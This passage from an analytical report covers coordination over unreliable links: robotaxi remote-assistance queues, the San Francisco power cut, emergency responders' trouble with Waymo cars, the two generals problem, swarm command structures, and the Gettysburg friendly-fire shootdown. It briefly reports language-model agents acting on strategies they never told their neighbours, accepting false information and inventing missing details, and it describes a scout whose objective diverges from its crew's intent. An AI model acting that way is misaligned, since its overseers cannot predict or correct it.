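If each car needs two minutes of help every two hours, neglect time is 118 minutes, interaction time is 2 minutes and the fan-out is 60. The fleet would keep 50 assistants busy and leave 20 free. If requests came at random moments, about one in 200 would have to wait, usually for a few seconds, according to a standard queueing formula. Two minutes is probably too long for the average question, since Waymo speaks of seconds, so its staffing looks ample on an ordinary day.

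The simple formula ignores waiting. Missy Cummings, the engineer who led the missile-planning experiment described earlier, worked with colleagues on a correction that adds the average waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If cars waited two minutes on average for two minutes of help, the fan-out would fall from 60 to about 30. The correction counts a minute in the queue the same as a minute of help, which suits a taxi blocking a junction better than one parked at the kerb. It also needs the waiting time as an input, but that time depends on how many cars each assistant serves, so a planner has to work out both together, usually by simulation.

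Both versions describe an average day. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once and all 70 assistants are free, the wait depends almost entirely on how long each answer takes.

| Time to help one car | Wait for the last of 1,000 cars |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

These estimated waits are too short if the other 2,000 cars keep asking for help at their usual rate. With two-minute answers, those cars would occupy 33 assistants, and the remaining 37 would need almost an hour to clear the backlog. Waits would be even longer if the same cars kept asking. A thousand cars that each needed two minutes of help every ten minutes would occupy 200 assistants, so with 70 on duty the queue would grow until the company took cars off the road.

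### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

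SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during the December power outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. The count of stoppages is easier to believe, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

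The scale is close to that of the hypothetical surge, but the cause can't have been a single burst of quick questions, because 70 assistants taking ten seconds over each would have answered 1,600 in about four minutes. Either the cars sent new requests at junction after junction, or the answers took much longer than usual, or fewer assistants were available than the 70 reported later. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many assistants it had for its fleet or how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

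The queue may also have served cars in a poor order. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at the university, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before the next could. If ten cars stand in one lane, helping the ninth achieves nothing until the eight in front have gone. A system that treats each request separately will waste some of its scarce assistants' time.

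Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Robotaxis generally stop and request help when they can't resolve a situation, so a problem that affects many of them at once stops them all. Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they would request help less often at junctions with failed traffic lights. This lengthens neglect time in the formula and should work well in the next power cut, but it would do little in a flood or an earthquake, where the cars would need help with other problems.

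Zoox, a rival taxi company, told Markey that it tracks its staff's workload in real time. When the workload is too heavy, it brings in more people, passes work to another centre or takes cars out of service. The company can do this without predicting what will go wrong, but it works only if the company withdraws cars before the queue for remote help strands them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argues that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

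### The officer in the road

A fire officer who finds a driverless car blocking the street has the legal authority to order it away. But the car responds only to its own software and, within limits, to its remote crew, so she has no direct control over it. She can try four things, but responders in San Francisco and Austin had trouble with three of them.

| What the officer can do | What it depends on | What happened |
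|---|---|---|
| Wave the car on | Software that recognises hand signals | In Austin, several minutes of signalling had no effect |
| Phone the company's hotline | Staff free to answer | In San Francisco, one call spent 53 minutes on hold |
| Get in and drive it away | A trained officer with time to spare | In Austin, an officer cleared the street within two minutes |
| Ask for a closed zone around the scene | The company drawing it fast and wide enough | In Austin, the zone was much smaller than the city expected |

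The three Austin cases come from one night. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street, killing three people and injuring 15 others before he too died. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got in and drove the car into a parking garage. City officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the blockage did not significantly affect patient care.

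A few streets away, four or five more Waymo cars had stopped at a junction that the fire department was using as a corridor for ambulances. The Austin Chronicle quotes a battalion chief as saying that firefighters and police signalled to the cars for several minutes, while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote crew. A police lieutenant said his department had been noticing this weakness since July 2023, and that the cars obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers.

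Fire crews have had similar problems at ordinary fires. In October 2025, a Waymo car drove into a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides from when the company Cruise also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, states that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot are much faster than anything the companies offer instead.

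A car that obeyed anyone who waved at it would be easy to abuse, so the companies have some reason for caution. If ignoring a real officer is 50 times as harmful as moving on at a false signal, the rule for doubtful orders suggests that the car should move whenever the chance that the officer is real exceeds about 2%. A person in uniform beside flashing lights easily passes that test. But a robber could order the car to stop and unlock its doors, so the companies could reasonably require better proof for that order.

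The hotline has the opposite problem, because it can establish who is calling but works only if the remote crew has time to answer. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times during the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to emergency crews. The officer's only line to the company was therefore slowest when the most cars were in the way, much as the scout's radio link might fail where the hazards are. A separate team that answers only emergency calls would avoid this, but its staff would be idle on most days.

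Closed zones need no conversation at the scene. Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. A car at 25 miles an hour covers that distance in 27 seconds, so a company that takes ten minutes to draw the zone will usually be too late for the cars already near the scene. The zone also does not by itself move a car that has stopped inside it. A city's dispatch computer could automatically send the boundary to every company when an emergency call comes in, which would remove most of the delay.

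Getting into the car worked best on 1 March, but it took an officer away from a mass shooting. At the San Francisco hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that driverless car companies rely too heavily on emergency crews to move their cars. San Antonio's police and fire departments had received training and written guidance for the task by March 2026, while Dallas was still working out its procedures a few weeks after Waymo's cars arrived there. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has produced a guide for emergency crews and a second guide that helps them recognise automated vehicles.

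### Who can make the companies change

Texas cities can't set their own rules for driverless cars, because a 2017 state law reserved that power to the state. From the end of May 2026, a 2025 law requires companies to get authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles before their cars may carry passengers. The department can suspend or revoke an authorisation. A company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law. It must also supply a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles, but published accounts of the law describe no requirement that they respond to an officer.

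Fines have had little visible effect on Waymo's cars. Austin's school district issued the company at least 25 tickets for passing stopped buses between August 2025 and March 2026, and Waymo paid them on time. An assistant police chief for the district told The Texas Tribune that human drivers seldom offend again after a ticket, while the Waymo cars continued to. A ticket can change one driver's behaviour, but a fleet running the same program changes only when the company rewrites it. A more useful penalty would therefore be one large enough to affect the company's engineering priorities, such as a suspended authorisation.

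California's AB 1777 covers how driverless car companies must communicate with emergency crews and keep cars out of closed zones. San Francisco officials told Waymo in March that they expected it to comply with the law.

Officials from both cities complained to federal regulators in a private meeting. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, which draws on a recording of the meeting, reports that one police official said the companies put hundreds of cars on the road before the technology was ready. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that the officials thought Waymo's own responses during emergencies had also declined. They may be right, but a growing fleet would produce more bad encounters even if each car had improved, and neither city has published the number of incidents per mile.

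The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, wrote to the developers on 8 July 2026. It described a clear pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator rejected the defence that such scenes are rare exceptions and called the failure a "functional insufficiency". The agency asked companies to put their resources into the problem at once and promised meetings by the end of the month.

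When NHTSA told companies to address self-driving cars' interference with emergency vehicles, it did not set a standard that a car must meet, a deadline for meeting it or a penalty for missing it, though it reminded them that it has enforcement powers. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency named no companies or specific incidents. The same administration was loosening federal rules to speed up deployment, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

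### What the companies say in reply

Waymo apologised for the December disruption. It told the San Francisco hearing that it had adjusted its software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to handle its cars. It sent nobody to a public meeting of two Austin council committees in April 2026. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered the city's questions and supplied a confidential account of the night of the shooting.

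Waymo's main defence is its crash record. It told Markey that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure, and the comparison depends on how closely the human drivers' roads and conditions matched those of its cars. Still, the difference is large and covers many miles, and preventing those crashes could easily outweigh the harm done by blocked ambulances.

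There is less evidence for claims about deaths. The Texas Tribune quotes a transport researcher who says that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, so even zero driverless deaths over that distance could not establish a much lower rate with any confidence.

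The crash record also leaves out the harm that fire and ambulance crews complain of. It would not include a patient whose ambulance spent 40 minutes behind a stalled car, or a fire that spread while a car sat on the hose. Austin's public record of problems, which held 248 reports by spring 2026, includes blocked streets and ignored officers, but it relies on what people submit and nobody verifies the entries. A regulator could measure the harm directly by requiring each company to report every stop that obstructs an emergency vehicle, how long it lasted and how long the company took to answer the phone.

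## Why several crews cannot coordinate on uncertain messages

Usually only one driverless car has to move to let a blocked ambulance through. Crews that must move together have a harder problem, because each needs to know what the others will do and may have only an unreliable radio to find out. Sending more messages makes it less likely that only some of them will move, but no number of messages can rule it out.

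### The two generals

Computer scientists illustrate this problem with a story about two generals. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) traces it to a 1975 paper and to Jim Gray's 1978 work on databases. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two army divisions camped on hills on either side of an enemy valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the valley, where the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will.

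General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message reaches General B. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. The proof that this never ends in certainty has four steps:

1. Suppose some plan makes the generals attack together after a certain number of delivered messages and never lets either attack alone.
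2. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks in either case.
3. Since nobody ever attacks alone, the other general must also attack, even if the last message never reaches him. The plan therefore works without that message.
4. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on back to the first. The generals would then attack after no messages at all, although B has never heard of the plan.

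That is impossible, so no such plan exists. Even if every messenger gets through, the generals can't both be sure of it. The proof depends on their demand for certainty, though. Halpern and Moses note that, given suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, it is easy to design a plan in which the second general very probably joins the attack.

### Common knowledge

Each delivered message adds one layer to what the generals know about each other. After the first, B knows the plan. After the second, A knows that B knows it, and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, and that unreliable messages can't create it. A fact can become common knowledge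 over such a link only if it would have become common knowledge without any messages. For example, crews with a shared clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

People can act differently when a fact is common knowledge than when each of them merely knows it. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that she is. Both say no the first time. Each then realises that the other would have said yes if she had seen a clean forehead, so both say yes the second time. Before the announcement, each child knew that somebody was muddy but not that the other knew, so telling them privately would not have helped. A commander who wants two crews to act together should therefore brief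 them in the same room.

Even a link that never loses messages can fail to create common knowledge if the delay varies. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after half a second and doesn't state when it was sent. Halpern and Moses show that each further layer of "I know that you know" then takes another half second, so common knowledge, which requires infinitely many layers, is never reached.

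### The electronic mail game

Even a long chain of confirmations can be much worse than common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example. Two players each choose A or B. In some situations both should choose A, and in others both would gain by choosing B, but only the first player learns which situation they are in. If B is better, her computer emails the second player's computer, which confirms automatically, and the computers go on confirming until an email gets lost. A player who chooses B alone loses more than she could gain if both chose it, while a player who chooses A when B is better neither gains nor loses.

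In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, A has a 51% chance of being right. If each email has a 10% chance of getting lost and the second player receives none, either A is right (51%) or B is right and the first email got lost (4.9%). The chance that A is right is then 91%, so he chooses A.

If the first player has sent an email and received no confirmation, either her email got lost (10%) or his confirmation did (9%). The chance that he received nothing, and will choose A, is therefore 10/19, or 53%. If she chose B, she would probably be the only one, so she also chooses A. If the second player has confirmed once and heard nothing more, there is the same 53% chance that his message was lost and that she will choose A. The argument repeats for any number of emails, so rational players choose A even after a thousand confirmations. The odds never improve because the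 exchange always ends with a lost message, and neither player can tell whose it was. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

The players would do better with fewer messages. If the computers sent one email and no confirmations, the first player could choose B with a 90% chance that the second would join her, which is worthwhile unless the loss from acting alone is at least nine times the gain from acting together. The result also depends on who is harmed by a mismatch. In a column, both crews suffer when one turns alone, so a cautious crew can't protect itself by refusing to turn.

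People don't behave like Rubinstein's players. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had 802 people play a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart and choose between the canteen and their offices. Each player knows only her own arrival time. They should meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, but they lose heavily if they choose differently. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, since her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must therefore worry that her colleague arrived at 8:50, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time.

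If both players always went to their offices, each would keep \$9.80 of a \$10 bonus. The 680 people who played online for money kept \$2.36 on average. Most went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40 or earlier, and about half did when they arrived at 8:50. When asked afterwards what time they could have agreed on as safe, fewer than 4% of all participants correctly answered that there was none.

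Going to the canteen at 8:10 was reasonable, however, because nearly everyone else who arrived early went too. A player who followed the perfectly safe strategy alone would often have been in her office while her colleague waited in the canteen. The losses came mainly near the boundary, when one player arrived at 8:50. Crews who improvise a rule such as "turn if we have enough confirmations" create a similar boundary, and different crews may put it in different places.

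### Two vehicles and a 10% chance of loss

Suppose the crew in front learns that the left-hand track is better and radios the crew behind to take it, over a link that loses one message in ten at random. If both crews turn left, they lose nothing. If both drive on, they lose 20 by taking the worse route, and if they split, they lose 100. After sending the order, the front crew is 90% sure that it arrived. A reply makes the front crew certain, but the crew behind is then only 90% sure that its reply arrived.

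The crews might agree to exchange a fixed number of messages, each answering the one before, with each crew turning only if it receives every message due to it. They then act differently only if every message but the last arrives.

| Messages required | Both turn | Neither turns | They split | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 9% | 11 |
| 3 | 73% | 19% | 8% | 11.9 |
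| 5 | 59% | 34% | 7% | 13.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 16.1 |

Each extra confirmation makes a split slightly rarer, mostly because the crews miss the turn more often. If the penalty for taking the worse route were less than 10, they should simply drive on. With this rule, waiting for a confirmation is never worthwhile, even if it takes no time.

The crews do much better if the front crew commits to turning. It repeats the order several times and then turns regardless of what it hears back, and the crew behind turns if it receives any copy. Suppose each copy takes a second and each second of delay adds a loss of 0.5.

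| Copies sent | Chance that none arrives | Loss from splitting | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 2 | 2.01 |

Sending a fourth copy takes more time than it saves. One acknowledgement helps because it lets the front crew stop sending early. If the crew waits a second for a reply after each of its first two copies, it can stop after the first copy 81% of the time, and the total falls to about 1.3. Confirming the reply would not help, since the crew behind is already going to turn. This plan is consistent with the proof because the front crew has given up certainty and will turn alone about once in a thousand times.

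The calculation assumes that losses are independent. If a hill blocks the radio for the whole approach 2% of the time, sending more copies cannot bring the risk of a split below 2%. An enemy who can choose which messages to jam is a worse problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a method in which one party includes a secret random number in its messages. The parties disagree only if the number matches the point at which the enemy cut them off. With R rounds of messages, the chance of disagreement is 1/R, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee less if both must act whenever every message arrives. Twenty rounds would leave a 5% risk, and a 1% risk would take 100 rounds.

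### What crews can agree before the link fails

Messages can't create common knowledge over a bad link, so crews have to rely on what they settled beforehand. Drivers know what a red light means and expect other drivers to know it, because they all had to learn it for their licences. Aviation's rule that pilots follow the cockpit computer is a similar convention. Conventions fail when crews have learned different versions, for example because one trained with an older manual, or when a situation arises that nobody foresaw.

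A lost-link procedure sets in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact with its remote crew. The drone might circle for five minutes and then fly home along a set route, which the crew can clear without hearing from it. This works only if the drone can still fly the route and both sides notice the loss. If only the drone's transmitter fails, the drone will still hear its crew and carry on with the mission, while they assume it is flying home. Each side could include in every heartbeat message the number of the last one it received, so that the drone can tell when its own messages are not getting through.

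The people nearby also need time to react. Suppose the scout stops on the track when it loses its link, and the crew behind it notices after six seconds without a heartbeat signal. At 10 metres per second, the crew travels 60 metres before it starts to brake, so it must follow at a greater distance than that. An enemy who knows the procedure can also trigger it by jamming the link, then wait where the vehicle will stop.

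In a time-triggered plan, the crews agree to act at a set time, such as turning at 4:10. Halpern and Moses call the resulting state timestamped common knowledge, because each crew knows the plan when its own clock shows that time. The plan assumes the clocks agree. Ordinary quartz clocks can drift by about two seconds a day, so two clocks set a day earlier might differ by nearly four seconds if they drift in opposite directions. At 10 metres per second, that is nearly 40 metres of travel.

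A time-triggered plan is hard to cancel. If the front crew finds at 4:05 that the track has flooded, its message calling off the turn can get lost just as easily as an order. The crews can agree that the plan stands unless both hear otherwise, or that it lapses unless they confirm it at 4:05, but a lost message can cause a mistake under either rule. The first rule risks carrying out a plan that should have been cancelled, and the second risks dropping one that should have gone ahead, so the crews have to choose between these risks beforehand.

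Crews with a single leader don't need to agree among themselves, because one person decides and the rest follow. But the leader's orders can still get lost, and the leader can be killed or out of contact, so armed forces name successors in advance. Suppose the commander of a column of five vehicles rides in the first, and the crews of the second and third are next in line. An explosion destroys the first vehicle, and a hill blocks the second's radio contact with the other three. The second crew takes command, as planned. The third crew, hearing nothing from either vehicle, also takes command. The two may give opposite orders, and any crew that later hears both can't tell which to obey.

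Computer networks have the same problem when a backup machine takes over from one that is still running. A common remedy is to let a machine lead only while more than half of the group answer it, and to let each member answer only one leader at a time. In the column, the third crew would have three votes out of five and the second only its own, so the third would command. A successor must also wait long enough for a leader who is only cut off to notice that he has lost his majority. The remedy fails if the hill leaves two surviving vehicles on each side, because neither side has three votes. It also doesn't help a group of only two vehicles, because a majority of two is both, so neither crew could command without the other's vote.

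Sometimes a crew can choose an action that is safe whatever its partner does. If slowing to walking pace and keeping to one side lost 5 in every case, it would be better than turning after a single message, but not better than turning after three. Such an action isn't always available; an aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air. It also has to remain safe when everyone chooses it. During the power cut in San Francisco, stopping was a reasonable choice for each driverless taxi, but together the stopped taxis blocked streets that fire engines needed.

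### Central and decentralised command of uncrewed vehicles

One person can't steer a whole group of uncrewed vehicles, so the group needs a system of control. Under central control, a command station collects reports from every vehicle and sends each one its orders. Under decentralised control, each vehicle decides what to do based on its own sensors and messages from nearby vehicles. Under hybrid control, the station sets the overall plan and the vehicles work out the details.

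In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, a German Aerospace Center paper, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) rated the three arrangements for missions where failure would be very harmful.

| | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
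| Ease of human oversight | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robustness of communication | Medium | High | High |

The paper favours central control, mainly because a person can understand and correct one decision-maker more easily than many. The abstract claims that central control with backups is better on every measure, but the ratings put it behind on two, even after crediting it with backup equipment. The ratings summarise trends in earlier studies, not results from a new experiment.

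Central control also depends heavily on the communication link. If each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, an order sent once reaches all ten vehicles in a group only 35% of the time, though sending three copies raises this to 99%. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend a backup command station that takes over automatically when the main one fails. This reduces the risk of losing command, but both stations could then give orders at once unless something like a majority rule prevents it.

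Decentralised groups don't depend on a single station, but their members still have to agree. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, gives the example of drones that map an area together and share out the work of any drone that drops out. Two drones that both take over the missing strip only waste time, but the same misunderstanding could be deadly if the task were to attack a target. The article also describes a proposal for people to steer a few selected leaders within a swarm, which would restore some oversight but also bring back the problem of replacing a lost leader.

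Software that communicates in ordinary language can misunderstand a message that arrives intact, whereas the two generals only had to worry about messages being lost. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested groups of language models on problems they had to solve by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, a model followed an assumed strategy without telling its neighbours, and models sometimes accepted false information without question. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the meaning of messages can drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. Neither paper tested vehicles, but they suggest that an acknowledgement such as "received" doesn't establish that the two sides mean the same thing. A fixed list of short orders leaves less room for drift.

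### Mission command

Mission command is an older way to manage without constant communication. The commander tells subordinates what they must achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. It grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian army practice, and many Western armies have adopted it. The briefing on intent described earlier, to reach the crossroads by dawn with all the vehicles, is an example. If several crews have heard it, a crew that loses contact can also expect the others to keep heading there.

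The crews must have enough in common to predict one another's choices. Shared training helps, and so does having subordinates explain their plans back to the commander, which checks that they understood the purpose of their orders. Crews that choose their own methods can collide, so commanders usually also set limits, such as separate areas for each unit or a time before which nobody may cross a road.

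People and machines may infer different ways to achieve the same purpose. The Australian article argues that the two don't strictly share goals. Human goals are largely qualitative, whereas a machine optimises a numerical function its designers wrote to match them. Suppose the scout's function awards one point for each of three vehicles that reaches the crossroads by dawn. On the valley road, each vehicle has a 15% chance of being destroyed, but any that survive will arrive on time. On the ridge road, no vehicle is in danger, but the whole column has a 40% chance of being late.

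The scout expects 2.55 points from the valley and 1.8 from the ridge, so it chooses the valley. The crew considers a late vehicle nearly as good as a punctual one, worth perhaps 0.9 points, so it expects 2.88 from the ridge and goes that way. They have split up even though each followed the purpose as it understood it. The scout's scoring function gives a late vehicle no more points than a destroyed one, which nobody would have noticed on nights when the safe road was also the fast one.

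A scout that runs on a language model could also act on invented details. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such software may make up what an ambiguous message leaves out, and "by dawn with all vehicles" leaves out a great deal. Human crews also misread a commander's intent, and two officers might well disagree about the ridge. But officers who have trained together have some idea of when they will disagree, while a crew may have seen the scout only on nights when its choices matched theirs.

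Rehearsal can expose some of these differences. Before setting out, the crew could ask the scout which road it would take if the bridge were down, one vehicle broke down, or dawn were an hour away, and correct the function when an answer surprised them. In cases nobody rehearsed, it may be safer for a scout that has lost contact to follow a simple lost-link procedure, such as stopping at the last junction, than to pursue the purpose by its own route. This may serve the mission less well, but the crew will know where to find the scout.

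## How misread partners lead to friendly fire and escalation

The crew that took the ridge road might later see a vehicle moving along the valley, sending no signal. It is the scout, but the crew expects no friend down there. If the crew is armed and opens fire, the crews behind will see the flash and conclude that there is an enemy in the valley. Many cases of friendly fire, meaning attacks on one's own side or an ally, follow much the same sequence:

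1. A partner's identity signal is missing or wrong.
2. A crew reads the gap as a sign of an enemy.
3. The crew acts on that reading.
4. Others take the act as evidence that an enemy is there.

Military aircraft normally identify themselves through identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship, aircraft or ground station sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. No answer may mean an enemy, but it can also result from a broken transponder, an outdated code or a fault in the equipment that sent the query.

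The fourth step can turn a weak reading into a confident one. Suppose a contact has a 20% chance of being hostile, and each crew, judging alone, is right 80% of the time. If one crew calls it hostile, the chance rises to 50%. Independent judgements from a second and a third crew would raise it to 80% and then 94%. But if those two crews call it hostile only because they saw the first one fire, their reports add no evidence. A commander who treats the three reports as independent will feel nearly certain that the contact is hostile, when the chance is still 50%.

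### The cruiser *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles for over a year. The carrier's jets had just bombed Houthi targets, and some were on their way back when the *Gettysburg* shot one down.

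The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the ships and aircraft it was protecting, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day strike group exercise to two days, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. The cruiser rejoined the group on 18 December and took no part in planning the strikes. Its watch team, the sailors on duty in its combat information centre, did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would return.

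The equipment that should have made up for this was unreliable. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. Air Force Times, whose account closely follows the Navy's investigation report, says it failed again that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time. The cruiser's IFF system also failed intermittently, sometimes showing old information. Crew members had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command.

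The Houthis hit back sooner than the strike group expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. Later, as the jets headed home, the cruiser reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land on it. At about the same time, the radar aircraft overhead had a fault of its own, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and a new watch team took over in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new team did not know about the IFF fault.

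| What the cruiser's watch team believed | What was true |
|---|---|
| IFF and Link 16 were working | IFF was faulty, and Link 16 had been failing for weeks |
| All friendly aircraft had landed | At least three jets were still in the air |
| Two unknown contacts were anti-ship cruise missiles | They were Super Hornets returning to the carrier |

At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the *Gettysburg* fired a missile at the first Super Hornet, a jet that had been refuelling others. The two men aboard watched the missile climb and assumed that the friendly ship had fired it at a Houthi drone they had been looking for. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it struck. A rescue crew later picked them up.

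The second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the cruiser and turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. He waited another second and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind, close enough to shake the jet, and fell into the sea. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

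Meanwhile, people in the strike group had begun to notice the mistake. At 11:25, the group's lawyer saw signs of a friendly aircraft on a contact that the cruiser had labelled a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us." By then it was too late for "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, to save the first jet. The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. After a friendly ship fires at a jet, the pilot needs to know whether to flee, land or hold course, and contradictory answers leave the pilot to guess.

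### What the investigators blamed

The investigators blamed the captain most. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it wrong given all the information he had, although earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his choices. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover.

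U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three wider causes: too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a subordinate's duty to point out a mistake and keep insisting until someone deals with it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs and relied too heavily on the ship's technology.

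The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the broken IFF system and with the faults the investigators listed. The Navy says it has since spent more than \$55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system that the cruiser shares with many other warships, and that other types of ship also had the problem connecting IFF to Aegis.

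Correcting only one of the false beliefs might not have been enough, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that ten friendly jets approach for every enemy missile, and that IFF fails to identify 5% of friends when it works and 50% when it is faulty. If a contact doesn't answer, a crew that knows about the fault should estimate an 83% chance that it is a friend, and a crew that doesn't know should estimate 33%. If the crew instead thinks that nearly all the jets have landed, and expects only one friend for every ten missiles, those estimates fall to 5% and 0.5%. Telling the new watch team about the fault would therefore have done little good unless somebody had also told them that jets were still in the air.

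Even an 83% chance that the jet was a friend might not have been enough reason for a captain who could only fire or hold fire to hold fire. Hitting the jet could kill two people, while a missile that reached a ship could kill many more. If ignoring a real missile killed 20 people on average, the rule for doubtful orders would favour firing whenever the chance of a missile exceeded 2/22, or about 9%. Here that chance would be 17%.

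The case against the captain is therefore strongest on what his team could have checked before firing. The investigators found that people on watch across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also found that the group's admiral should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet. That is a demanding standard, because he had about a minute, but he could have met it without identifying the contact if he knew that the cruiser had probably just hit a friendly aircraft.

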